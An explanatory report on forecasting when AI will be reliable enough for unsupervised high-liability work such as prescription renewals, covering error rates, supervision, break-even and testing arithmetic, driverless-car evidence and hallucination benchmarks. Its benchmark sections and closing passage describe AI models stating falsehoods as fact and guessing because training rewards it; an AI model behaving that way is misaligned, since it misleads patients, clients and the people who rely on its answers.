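# Forecasting when AI will be reliable enough for high-liability work

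## What it means for AI to be reliable enough

In some jobs, such as prescribing drugs, driving a taxi or filing a brief in court, a single mistake can have heavy legal or financial consequences. AI systems already do parts of this work, but in much of it a person still checks the results before they take effect. Forecasting when AI will be reliable enough for these jobs means predicting when people can stop checking the results. For example, a patient has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for years and has a week of pills left. The question is whether an AI system may renew the prescription without a doctor reviewing it.

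For most such patients, the right decision is to renew the prescription. The system can confirm the drug and dose, ask about side effects and check for interactions with other medicines. It is more likely to miss what the patient does not mention or does not know. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), on a state pilot of AI renewals, lists information that a full medical record may contain but a pharmacy's record of past fills lacks. This includes kidney function and electrolyte tests, readings that show the patient's blood pressure is now too low, and a hospital's note that a doctor there stopped the drug. A system that renews without knowing about one of these has made an error, even if its conversation with the patient went well.

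### Errors, severity and nines

The error rate is the share of cases in which a system's output is wrong by a stated standard. The standard must be stated because reasonable reviewers will disagree about what counts as an error. For example, some would count it as an error if a system renewed a prescription without the blood test a careful doctor would have ordered first, even if the patient came to no harm. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. Renewing unchanged doses for stable adults is easier than handling every patient who asks, so the same software can have quite different error rates under the two conditions.

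Wrongly refusing a renewal is also an error, since the patient may go without the drug. Handing a doubtful case to a doctor is different, and Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. That is sensible, but a system that hands over every case would never make an error. An error rate should therefore be reported with the share of cases that the system settles by itself.

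Neither figure measures how severe an error is. A prescription renewal that arrives a day late counts as one error, and so does one that lets potassium build up until it disturbs the heart. Risk analysts often multiply the chance of a loss by its size, which helps but can still mislead. A 1-in-100 chance of losing $100 and a 1-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million both have an expected loss of $1, but few patients or insurers would treat them alike.

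Engineers describe very low error rates by counting "nines". Two nines means 99% success, three nines means 99.9%, and so on. The number of nines is −log₁₀(error rate), so a system that is right 95% of the time has about 1.3. Over a million renewals, two nines leave 10,000 errors, three nines leave 1,000 and five nines leave ten. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan summarise their work on AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) in *New Paper*. They put the requirement for autonomous high-stakes work at three to five nines, and argue that below that level, how a system fails still matters. Their range is a judgement, and its lower end allows a hundred times as many errors as its upper end.

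### Better than whom?

An AI system's error rate is usually compared with the human baseline, because doctors make mistakes too and would also fail a threshold of zero errors. The human baseline is the error rate of qualified people doing the same task under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people, lists some of these conditions, including the same instructions, answer format and tools.

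Even then, there may be no single human pass rate. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, doesn't report one. The stated reason is that the rate would depend on the experience of the people tested, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work first.

The same problem is more acute for prescription renewals. One baseline is a doctor with the full record, a recent blood test and time to think. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a more ordinary one, a covering clinician who briefly reviews each request in a queue of refills. It concluded that requiring full records for the AI would hold it to a standard that several existing channels do not meet. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), in a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot, used the first baseline, arguing that each refill requires a fresh clinical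 assessment. Both sides could accept the same figures showing that a system does better than the covering clinician but worse than the doctor with the full record. The office also conceded that its comparison was imperfect, because a missing history does the most harm in long-term illness.

### Why accuracy and reliability differ

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly, using a scheme borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering. The definition covers how consistently a system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, how well it signals that it is likely to fail, and how limited the harm is when it does.

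Two imaginary systems show why it matters whether errors are predictable. Each handles 1,000 prescription renewals and gets 950 right. System A is wrong about the 50 patients with reduced kidney function and right about everyone else. System B is wrong about 50 patients at random, and on a second run it would be wrong about a different 50 or so. A clinic that knows A's weakness can send those 50 patients to a doctor and let the software renew the other 950 prescriptions without an error. With B, someone has to check all 1,000 renewals to find the 50 wrong ones. If B handles every renewal for a patient who renews every 90 days, or about four times a year, that patient's chance of at least one wrong renewal in a year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or roughly 19%.

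System A is only better if somebody has found the pattern and the clinic can tell which patients fit it. Until then, A is the worse system for people with weak kidneys, who get the wrong answer every time. If System B's errors are independent, the clinic can run it three times on each case and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%. This doesn't help with System A, because it gets the same cases wrong on every run. But real models' errors are rarely independent. Pan and colleagues warn that copies of one model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate error rates gives too optimistic a result.

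Most real systems would fall somewhere between A and B, and much of their usefulness would depend on whether they can flag the cases they are likely to get wrong. Suppose B marks 100 of its 1,000 renewals as uncertain, and 45 of its 50 errors are among them. A doctor reviews those 100, and the other 900 go straight to the pharmacy with five errors, a rate of about 0.6%. B's accuracy is still 95%, so a forecaster who tracked only accuracy would miss the change that made the system more usable.

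### Supervised and unsupervised use

AI use is supervised if a person checks each output before it takes effect, and unsupervised if nobody does. Several arrangements fall between these two, and much of the argument about "autonomous" AI goes wrong because they sound alike.

The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing, splits autonomous medical AI into three levels in its *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*. The version described here predates revisions of May 2026. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a physician or other qualified professional must act to carry it out. At level II, the software starts the plan and gives an alert with a chance to override it. At level III, the software starts the plan, which goes ahead unless a physician takes the initiative to contest it. By the definition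 above, level I is supervised, level III is not, and level II is supervised only if somebody looks at the alert in time.

A doctor's name on a prescription gives the patient someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't mean the doctor checked that prescription. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every AI refill in the state's pilots carries a licensed physician's name, but the physician may approve it through a protocol set in advance. Reviewing refills afterward can prevent the same mistake from reaching later patients, but the first patient may already have taken the pills.

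Supervision lowers the accuracy a system needs because the reviewer catches some of its errors. If a system gets 5% of prescription renewals wrong and a doctor catches four in five of those errors, 1% of patients receive a wrong renewal. Without the doctor, the system's own error rate would have to fall to 1% to match that result. Reviewers also tire, and they tend to check less carefully after a long run of correct answers, so review may catch fewer errors than expected.

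### What makes a role high-liability

A high-liability role is one in which a single error can bring a lawsuit, a regulator's penalty or serious harm to a person. How strict the reliability threshold is depends a good deal on who pays for the error. A firm that can leave the loss with its customers has less reason to wait for a more reliable system. For example, Doctronic, the company in Utah's first renewal pilot, had terms of service that excluded liability for malpractice, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing that exclusion.

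How reliable AI has to be also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, an injured patient has to show that the professional took less than reasonable care, and a bad outcome alone does not prove it. A firm facing a negligence claim therefore has to worry about whether it met the accepted standard of care, which raises the dispute over the human baseline again. Under strict liability, which covers some defective products, the maker pays whether or not anyone was careless, so it has to worry about the error rate itself.

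How reliable an AI must be also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm it causes. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies financial transfers, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and it rates an agent as high-stakes if its statements can create legal liability for the firm that runs it. A wrong lisinopril renewal falls between reversible and irreversible, because a pharmacist may query it and the patient can stop taking the pills, provided that somebody notices the error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy demands more evidence from its pilots when the harm from a wrong answer would be worse or harder to reverse.

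The same model can therefore be reliable enough for one role and far from reliable enough for another. If a model that is wrong in 1% of cases handles 10,000 customer refunds of $50 each, it makes 100 mistakes and loses at most $5,000 in wrongful payments, which may be less than the cost of checking every refund. If it handles 10,000 prescriptions, it also makes 100 mistakes, some of which could seriously harm patients. *It's time to be right*, an essay by a software engineer at Amazon Web Services, similarly sorts AI agents by how often they err and how serious their errors are. It argues that where errors are rare but grave, the tool is mostly useful to experts who can find and fix them. A model could need that kind of supervision in prescribing for years while the same model processes refunds unattended.

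### Three dates that forecasts run together

"AI will be reliable enough to renew prescriptions by 2028" could refer to any of three events.

The crossing, when the system's true error rate falls below the threshold for the job, normally comes first. Nobody observes it directly, because a clinic, for example, sees only the errors that come to light in its own cases.

The demonstration comes next, when tests or records show with reasonable confidence that the error rate is below the threshold. This can happen long after the crossing, because rare errors take many cases to measure. Trials often cannot count errors, so they measure the share of the system's decisions that a reviewing professional endorses, and a professional may endorse a mistake. Pan and colleagues hold that the evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so a change of model, prompt or tool requires retesting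 whatever the change affects. If developers replace their models every few months and a proper trial takes a year, the demonstration may be delayed repeatedly, long after the error rate has fallen below the threshold.

Acceptance comes last, when a firm, a regulator or an insurer treats the evidence as sufficient and allows unsupervised use. These parties may disagree, and any of them may act before there is enough evidence. Utah waived rules that barred AI from handling prescriptions, and federal regulators signalled that they would not intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). At the time, there was still little evidence of how the system performed, in the view of Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The waiver opened a trial that began with doctors reviewing each renewal, so the state had accepted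 only an experiment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wants its pilots to leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule".

Suppose AI becomes reliable enough in 2027, researchers publish a trial large enough to show this in 2028, and an insurer first offers cover in 2030. Three forecasters could each name a different one of these years and all be right, because they would be forecasting different events. If insurers were still refusing cover in 2029, that would count against a forecast that they would accept AI by then, but it would be weak evidence about when AI became reliable enough.

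### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these dates ranges from probability theory to insurance policies, and most of it is more relevant to one date than to the others.

| Kind of evidence | What it could in principle show | Date it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical theory | How low the error rate must be for a given loss, and how many cases it takes to confirm it | Crossing and demonstration |
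| Benchmarks of factual accuracy | How often models give false answers to a fixed set of questions | Crossing |
| Benchmarks with repeated runs | Whether a system follows a firm's rules every time or only on average | Crossing |
| Extrapolated trends | When the error rate would reach the threshold if progress kept its pace | Crossing |
| Past forecasts | How far forecasters have missed, and in which direction | All three |
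| Medical trials and supervised pilots | Error or agreement rates with real patients | Demonstration |
| Driverless cars in service | How often unsupervised systems injure people, compared with human drivers | Demonstration and acceptance |
| Adoption data and incidents | Which jobs firms hand over, and what mistakes cost them | Acceptance |
| Regulators' rules | What test a system must pass before unsupervised use is lawful | Acceptance |
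| Insurance contracts | Whether a company with its own money at stake will cover the errors, and at what price | Acceptance |

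## Theory: how low the error rate must be and how much testing shows it

Probability theory can quantify how reliable AI must be for a job and how much testing is needed to show that a system meets that threshold, but it cannot predict when AI will reach it.

### The break-even rule

Every case costs something to handle and carries an expected loss. Unsupervised AI is cheaper than a person when

AI cost + (AI error rate × loss per error) < human cost + (human error rate × loss per error)

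Solving for the AI's error rate gives the break-even point, below which the AI is cheaper:

break-even AI error rate = human error rate + (human cost − AI cost) ÷ loss per error

Suppose the AI costs $4 a case, a person costs $40, and the person is wrong in 0.5% of cases. If an error costs $10,000, the $36 saved on each case pays for an extra 0.36 percentage points of errors, so the AI breaks even at an error rate of 0.86%. If an error costs $1 million, the break-even rate is about 0.50%, almost the same as the person's. For a $50 refund, it is 72.5%, because the person costs almost as much as the refund. That rate is too lenient in practice, since customers would soon learn to claim refunds they were not owed.

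As the stakes rise, then, the threshold falls towards the human error rate and never reaches zero.

The threshold can fall below the human error rate if an error by an AI costs more than the same error by a person. A jury might award more, or a regulator might suspend the whole service where it would have disciplined one employee. If an AI error costs three times as much, the threshold falls by two-thirds, to about 0.17% when a human error costs $1 million. At very high stakes, the threshold approaches the human error rate divided by this multiple. In this example, tripling the cost of an AI error relative to a human one lowers the threshold by more than raising the loss from $10,000 to $1 million does.

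The human rate in the rule has to be the rate for errors of that size. A person who made a million-dollar mistake in 0.5% of cases would cost an employer an expected $5,000 a case, which few employers could bear. Where mistakes are that expensive, people usually make them much less often. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, gives a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers in 2013, which is why a driverless car needs so many nines of reliability.

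Using the rule also requires knowing how severe an AI's errors are, but most benchmarks record only whether it passed or failed. *It's time to be right* calls for benchmarks that also record how severe the failures are.

### Adding a human reviewer

A firm can also keep the AI and pay someone to check its work. Suppose a review costs $10 a case and catches four in five errors. Dropping the reviewer saves $10 but lets those errors through, so it pays only if the AI's error rate is below

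review cost ÷ (share of errors caught × loss per error)

With a loss of $10,000 per error, the threshold is 0.125%, about a seventh of the rate at which the AI breaks even with a person working alone. With a loss of $1 million, it is 0.00125%, or one error in 80,000 cases. Here higher stakes do lower the threshold towards zero, because a $10 check is worth more when it prevents a larger loss.

| Loss per human error | AI alone is cheaper than a person below | The same, if an AI error costs three times as much | AI alone is cheaper than AI with a reviewer below |
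|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.86% | 0.29% | 0.125% |
| $100,000 | 0.54% | 0.18% | 0.0125% |
| $1 million | 0.50% | 0.17% | 0.00125% |

An AI could therefore be good enough to replace the person who does the work long before it is good enough to work without a reviewer. The last column is often the relevant one for forecasting unsupervised use.

Those figures assume a good reviewer. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulates clinicians who rely on AI advice and suggests that many are less effective. Experienced clinicians doing simple tasks could keep final errors below 10% with an AI that was wrong 19% of the time, so they removed about half of its errors. Novices doing complex tasks needed an AI that was wrong no more than about 11% of the time to meet the same limit, so they removed very few. The behavioural data behind the model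 came from outside nursing, so the contrast between the groups is more informative than the exact figures.

A poor reviewer may cost more than the losses they prevent. If each error loses $10,000 and the AI's error rate is 0.86%, a reviewer who catches one error in twenty prevents about $4 of losses per case and costs $10. Weak review therefore makes unsupervised use look better, even though the AI has not improved.

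### The law's version of the sum

American courts sometimes make a similar comparison when they decide whether someone was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank while its attendant was away. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Hand's test compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the gravity of the injury, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

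For an AI service, the precaution might be human review, and P would be the chance that the review prevents an error. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases, the reviewer catches four in five errors and an error costs $10,000, then P × L is $40, more than the $10 review costs. Dropping the review would be negligent by this test, even though the AI is as accurate as a person.

By the same arithmetic, a person working alone would also need a second check, but few professions require one. Courts consider customary practice as well as costs, so the formula is only a rough guide to what they would decide about AI. Legal scholars also disagree about how to read the case. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the one economists now use under that name.

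In Hand's test, L includes the harm to everyone affected. A firm working out its own break-even point may count only what it expects to pay, and so accept a higher error rate than a court would.

### The cost of waiting

If AI must be much better than people before it is used, people go on making harmful errors in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that estimates how such a delay for self-driving cars would affect the number of lives saved. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not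 save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves ran.

Part of their reasoning is that cars learn from driving, so releasing them early makes them safer sooner. This applies less well to renewing prescriptions, because a system can learn from its mistakes while a doctor is still catching them. Keeping it under supervision therefore need not slow its progress much. Delay would still take up doctors' time, and some patients would wait longer for their pills.

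Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither the spouse nor Nuro had influenced the research.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects on ethical grounds that early release can transfer risk from future users to current ones. If the cars are 10% safer from the first day, current users also gain on average. The objection is stronger when nobody can be sure the cars are safer, as is usual with a new system.

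### How safe people want machines to be

Surveys tend to find that people hold machines to a higher standard than humans. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, surveyed about 1,050 people in China and South Korea. Some rated how acceptable they found various levels of risk from human-driven cars, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and others did the same for self-driving cars. The researchers compared the levels of risk that the same share of each group would accept. For deaths, the comparison implied that respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In follow-up experiments that described a taxi driver and a self-driving car as equally safe, people trusted the car less, which explained why they found its risks less acceptable.

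The gap was smaller in an informal poll at a Danish hospital. According to *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 44 radiology staff would on average accept errors in 11.3% of human reports on knee osteoarthritis and 6.8% of AI reports. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% wanted an AI's error rate to match that of the best-performing dermatologist.

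If these preferences led to lost customers or larger damages, they would raise the penalty ratio in the break-even rule. With a human error rate of 0.5% and very high stakes, the threshold would be about 0.30% at the Danish ratio of about 1.7, and about 0.11% at a ratio of 4.5, which is from the middle of the range for cars.

But people often live with risks they call unacceptable. Half the Korean respondents would accept no more than about one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but the actual rate was 8.5. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times what half the respondents would accept. Liu and colleagues suggest that people tolerate the higher risk because they need cars. People may come to tolerate AI's errors for the same reason.

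The preference for human decision-makers can also shrink when people have to weigh it against other things. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding on further treatment. They cared much more about the error rate and about having the result checked than about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

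The risk of systematic errors is also a good reason to be stricter with machines. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, two participants pointed out that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm, while an AI's errors are systematic and could be catastrophic. Insurers similarly worry about many claims arriving at once. An average error rate does not capture this risk, so two systems with the same rate may need different thresholds.

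### How many clean cases it takes

Once a firm or regulator has chosen a threshold, someone has to show that the system meets it. If a system has an error rate of e, the chance that it gets n independent cases all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a system handles n cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the system would get through n cases without an error less than 5% of the time.

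By this rule, showing a 99.9% success rate takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and showing 99.999% takes about 300,000. For the error rates given above as thresholds, showing 0.86% takes about 350 error-free cases and showing 0.17% takes about 1,800. Showing that the AI is reliable enough to drop the reviewer when an error costs $1 million takes about 240,000.

A system that only just meets the threshold will almost always fail such a test. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. At an error rate of 0.05% the chance is 22%, and at 0.01% it is 74%. Testers can allow some errors if they use more cases. With one error, it takes about 4,700 cases to show 99.9% success, and with two it takes about 6,300. To pass quickly, a system must therefore have an error rate several times lower than the threshold.

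Someone also has to judge each result correctly. Graders who are wrong 0.5% of the time will misjudge about 1,500 of 300,000 cases. A system that is 99.999% reliable would make about three errors in the same 300,000 cases, and those errors would be very hard to pick out from the graders' mistakes.

### Driving and flying

Measuring the rate of rare events such as road deaths takes an enormous amount of testing. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to support different safety claims with 95% confidence.

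| Claim | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

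The first row follows from the 3/n rule. The last row gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

Small improvements in safety take the most driving to show. By the same formula, it would take about 51 billion miles to show that self-driving cars cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers. In Kalra and Groves's first scenario, self-driving cars go on sale at that level of safety, so regulators could not have confirmed from test drives that the cars had reached it. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had passed such a threshold.

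These figures are calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed, but the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. Injury and crash rates are uncertain because many injuries and crashes go unreported.

Derek Jones, a software researcher, called Kalra and Paddock's choice of a 100-car fleet silly in an exchange with Strigini. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in only 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use at all, and 100,000 cars would already be mass use. Both are right, because testing before release cannot show that driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, but a large service can collect the evidence afterwards. Waymo's driverless taxis have already covered a distance comparable to the 275 million miles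 in the table. A much smaller fleet can measure the injury rate, because injuries are more common than deaths.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) had already made a similar argument about software for aircraft and nuclear plants. It concludes that someone with no prior opinion of a program, after watching it run for some time without failing, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. The usual requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To be even 50% confident that the program would run for a billion hours without failing, the observer would first have to watch it do so for that long, or about 114,000 years.

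Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed one military-style command and control system in which total testing time grew almost 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 units to 74,364. Over the same period, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054.

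Evidence from outside the test can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers assessors who are 90% confident, before any road tests, that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. A simple, well-checked safety system that can stop the car whenever its main software fails might justify this confidence. These assessors would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is as safe as a human driver. If they began with only 10% confidence, they would need 476 million.

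Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. A prescribing service could similarly use a fixed rule to block any renewal for a patient without a recent kidney test. The AI could then be less reliable, although the rule would send more patients to a doctor.

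### When the sums break down

The 3/n rule holds only if later cases resemble the test cases, the errors are independent and the system stays the same. AI services often violate all three conditions.

If a system renews 3,000 prescriptions in a test without an error, the upper bound on its overall error rate is 0.1%. But if only 30 of those patients had weak kidneys, the upper bound for that group is almost 10%. At a clinic for older people where a fifth of the patients have weak kidneys, up to about 2% of the system's renewals could then be wrong without contradicting the test. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, therefore estimates separate failure probabilities for different situations.

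Errors also tend to cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that causes a car to make several mistakes in a row. Test results can also be correlated because the cases are similar. If the 3,000 renewals came from 300 patients with ten near-identical requests each, the test provides little more evidence than 300 independent cases would, and the upper bound on the error rate is closer to 1% than to 0.1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation can make people dangerously overconfident. However, Salako and Zhao identify conditions under which assuming independence is still safe.

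Using a second AI to check the first one's work runs into the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Running several versions together improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. A patient record that leaves out a recent hospital stay would probably mislead both AIs.

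Pan and colleagues advise retesting whatever a model update affects, but this leaves open how much of the old evidence still counts. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) observe that assessors often reuse either all of it or none, and they offer a way to count part of it. Their example is a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. If assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as about 120 failure-free summer ones.

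Zhao and colleagues examine how much testing a new version of the software needs. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death that it needed to show it met the threshold of one death every 92 million miles. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessors' strong initial belief in the old version's safety carries over only partly to the new one.

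Frequent updates therefore limit how many nines a service can demonstrate. A service that renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and changes its model every three months handles 30,000 cases per version. If the count restarts with each version and the service makes no errors, it can show at most that its error rate is below 0.01%, which is four nines of reliability. To show five nines, it would have to keep the same model for two and a half years or renew ten times as many prescriptions a month.

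## Benchmarks of factual accuracy

A clinic that changes its AI model every few months has to restart its count of errors each time. A benchmark, or fixed set of test questions, partly avoids this problem because testers can give every new model the same questions. Benchmarks of factual accuracy measure how often a model states a falsehood as fact, which researchers call hallucination. They show whether these errors are becoming rarer, but each benchmark counts them differently.

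### How the tests count errors

The simplest tests consist of short questions with one right answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They chose questions that were hard for GPT-4 and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the test has 4,326 questions, and two leading models of 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got less than 40% right. GPT-4.5 reached 62.5% in early 2025.

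A score that counts only right answers treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and leaves abstentions, where the model declines to answer, at zero. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, give the formula:

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

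The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law and health. The model has no web access and is told to answer only if confident. A second AI model compares each answer with a reference answer. In November 2025 the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

Artificial Analysis reports that by autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra led its original AA-Omniscience test with a score of 44. The company replaced that test with a revised version in October. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the revised version with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

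Other tests give the model a document and check whether the document supports the model's answer. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, asks models to summarise articles. Its detection software gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as one hallucination, however many false details it contains. Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, but Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised. When Vectara launched a harder set of articles in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. The newer and generally stronger Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%.

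These rates depend heavily on the grader. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of about 1.5% on Vectara's older leaderboard. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports 15.85% for the same model, using a different AI judge and a wider mix of tasks.

Google's FACTS suite combines four tests, which cover questions about images, recall from memory, web search and answers based on a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages accuracy on the four into one score, and Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with about 69%. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the first version of the document test, which predates the suite. Three AI judges checked 1,719 long answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. An average can hide a weakness that matters for a particular job, and it can include skills the job doesn't need. A clinic that uses AI to read patient records, for example,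 has little need for it to identify objects in photographs.

AI companies also run private tests, which are harder to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that the company had briefly changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% before changing them back. The original figures show about a threefold improvement, and the temporary ones show a nearly fivefold improvement. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report did not give the number of questions in the test.

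### Tests of medical and legal work

A good answer to a patient needs more than correct facts. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, and doctors wrote criteria for each, such as telling the person to go to an emergency department. An AI grader awards points for each criterion the reply meets. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 60% when the test came out in 2025. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* adjusts scores on both tests for reply length. In the figures OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1% on HealthBench Professional and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.4%.

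A reply can lose points for leaving out useful advice, so a score of 58% can't be converted into an error rate and compared with a deployment threshold. A newer test of reading medical records comes closer to measuring an error rate. It has 60 questions about long, fragmented files, and an answer passes only if at least two of three AI judges find it complete and consistent with the record. An AI renewing lisinopril has a similar task when the note that stopped the drug is hard to find in a hospital file.

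In the best-known study in law, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and graded the answers by hand. Both companies had advertised their tools as avoiding invented citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. When a tool cites a real case that does not support its answer, the error is easy to miss because only someone who reads the case will notice it. Courts have already punished lawyers for citing cases that AI invented.

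Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a legal research report in October 2025. ChatGPT and three smaller legal products scored 74% to 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers in the comparison. The report can't show whether the tools in the Stanford study improved, because it tested different products and its score combined accuracy with other qualities.

Artificial Analysis and the legal AI company Harvey now run a legal test with a stricter standard. Models produce documents for 120 tasks in 24 practice areas, and three AI judges check each document against a list of criteria. A document that meets every criterion still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination.

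| Test | What counts against the model | Grader | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | A short answer that is wrong or missing | AI model | Under 40% right in 2024; 62.5% in early 2025 |
| AA-Omniscience | A wrong answer, which cancels a right one | AI model | Best net score 4.8 in November 2025 and 44 in autumn 2026; 54 on the revised test |
| Vectara's leaderboard | A summary with unsupported content | Vectara's software | Lowest rate 3.3% on the harder set, late 2025 |
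| FACTS suite | A failed answer on any of four tests | AI models | Best average about 69% in December 2025 |
| HealthBench Professional | Points lost against doctors' criteria | AI model | 58.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 |
| Stanford's legal study | A misstatement of law or a citation that doesn't support the claim | Researchers | 17% to 33% of answers in 2024 |

### Why models guess

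*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because their training and grading reward guessing.

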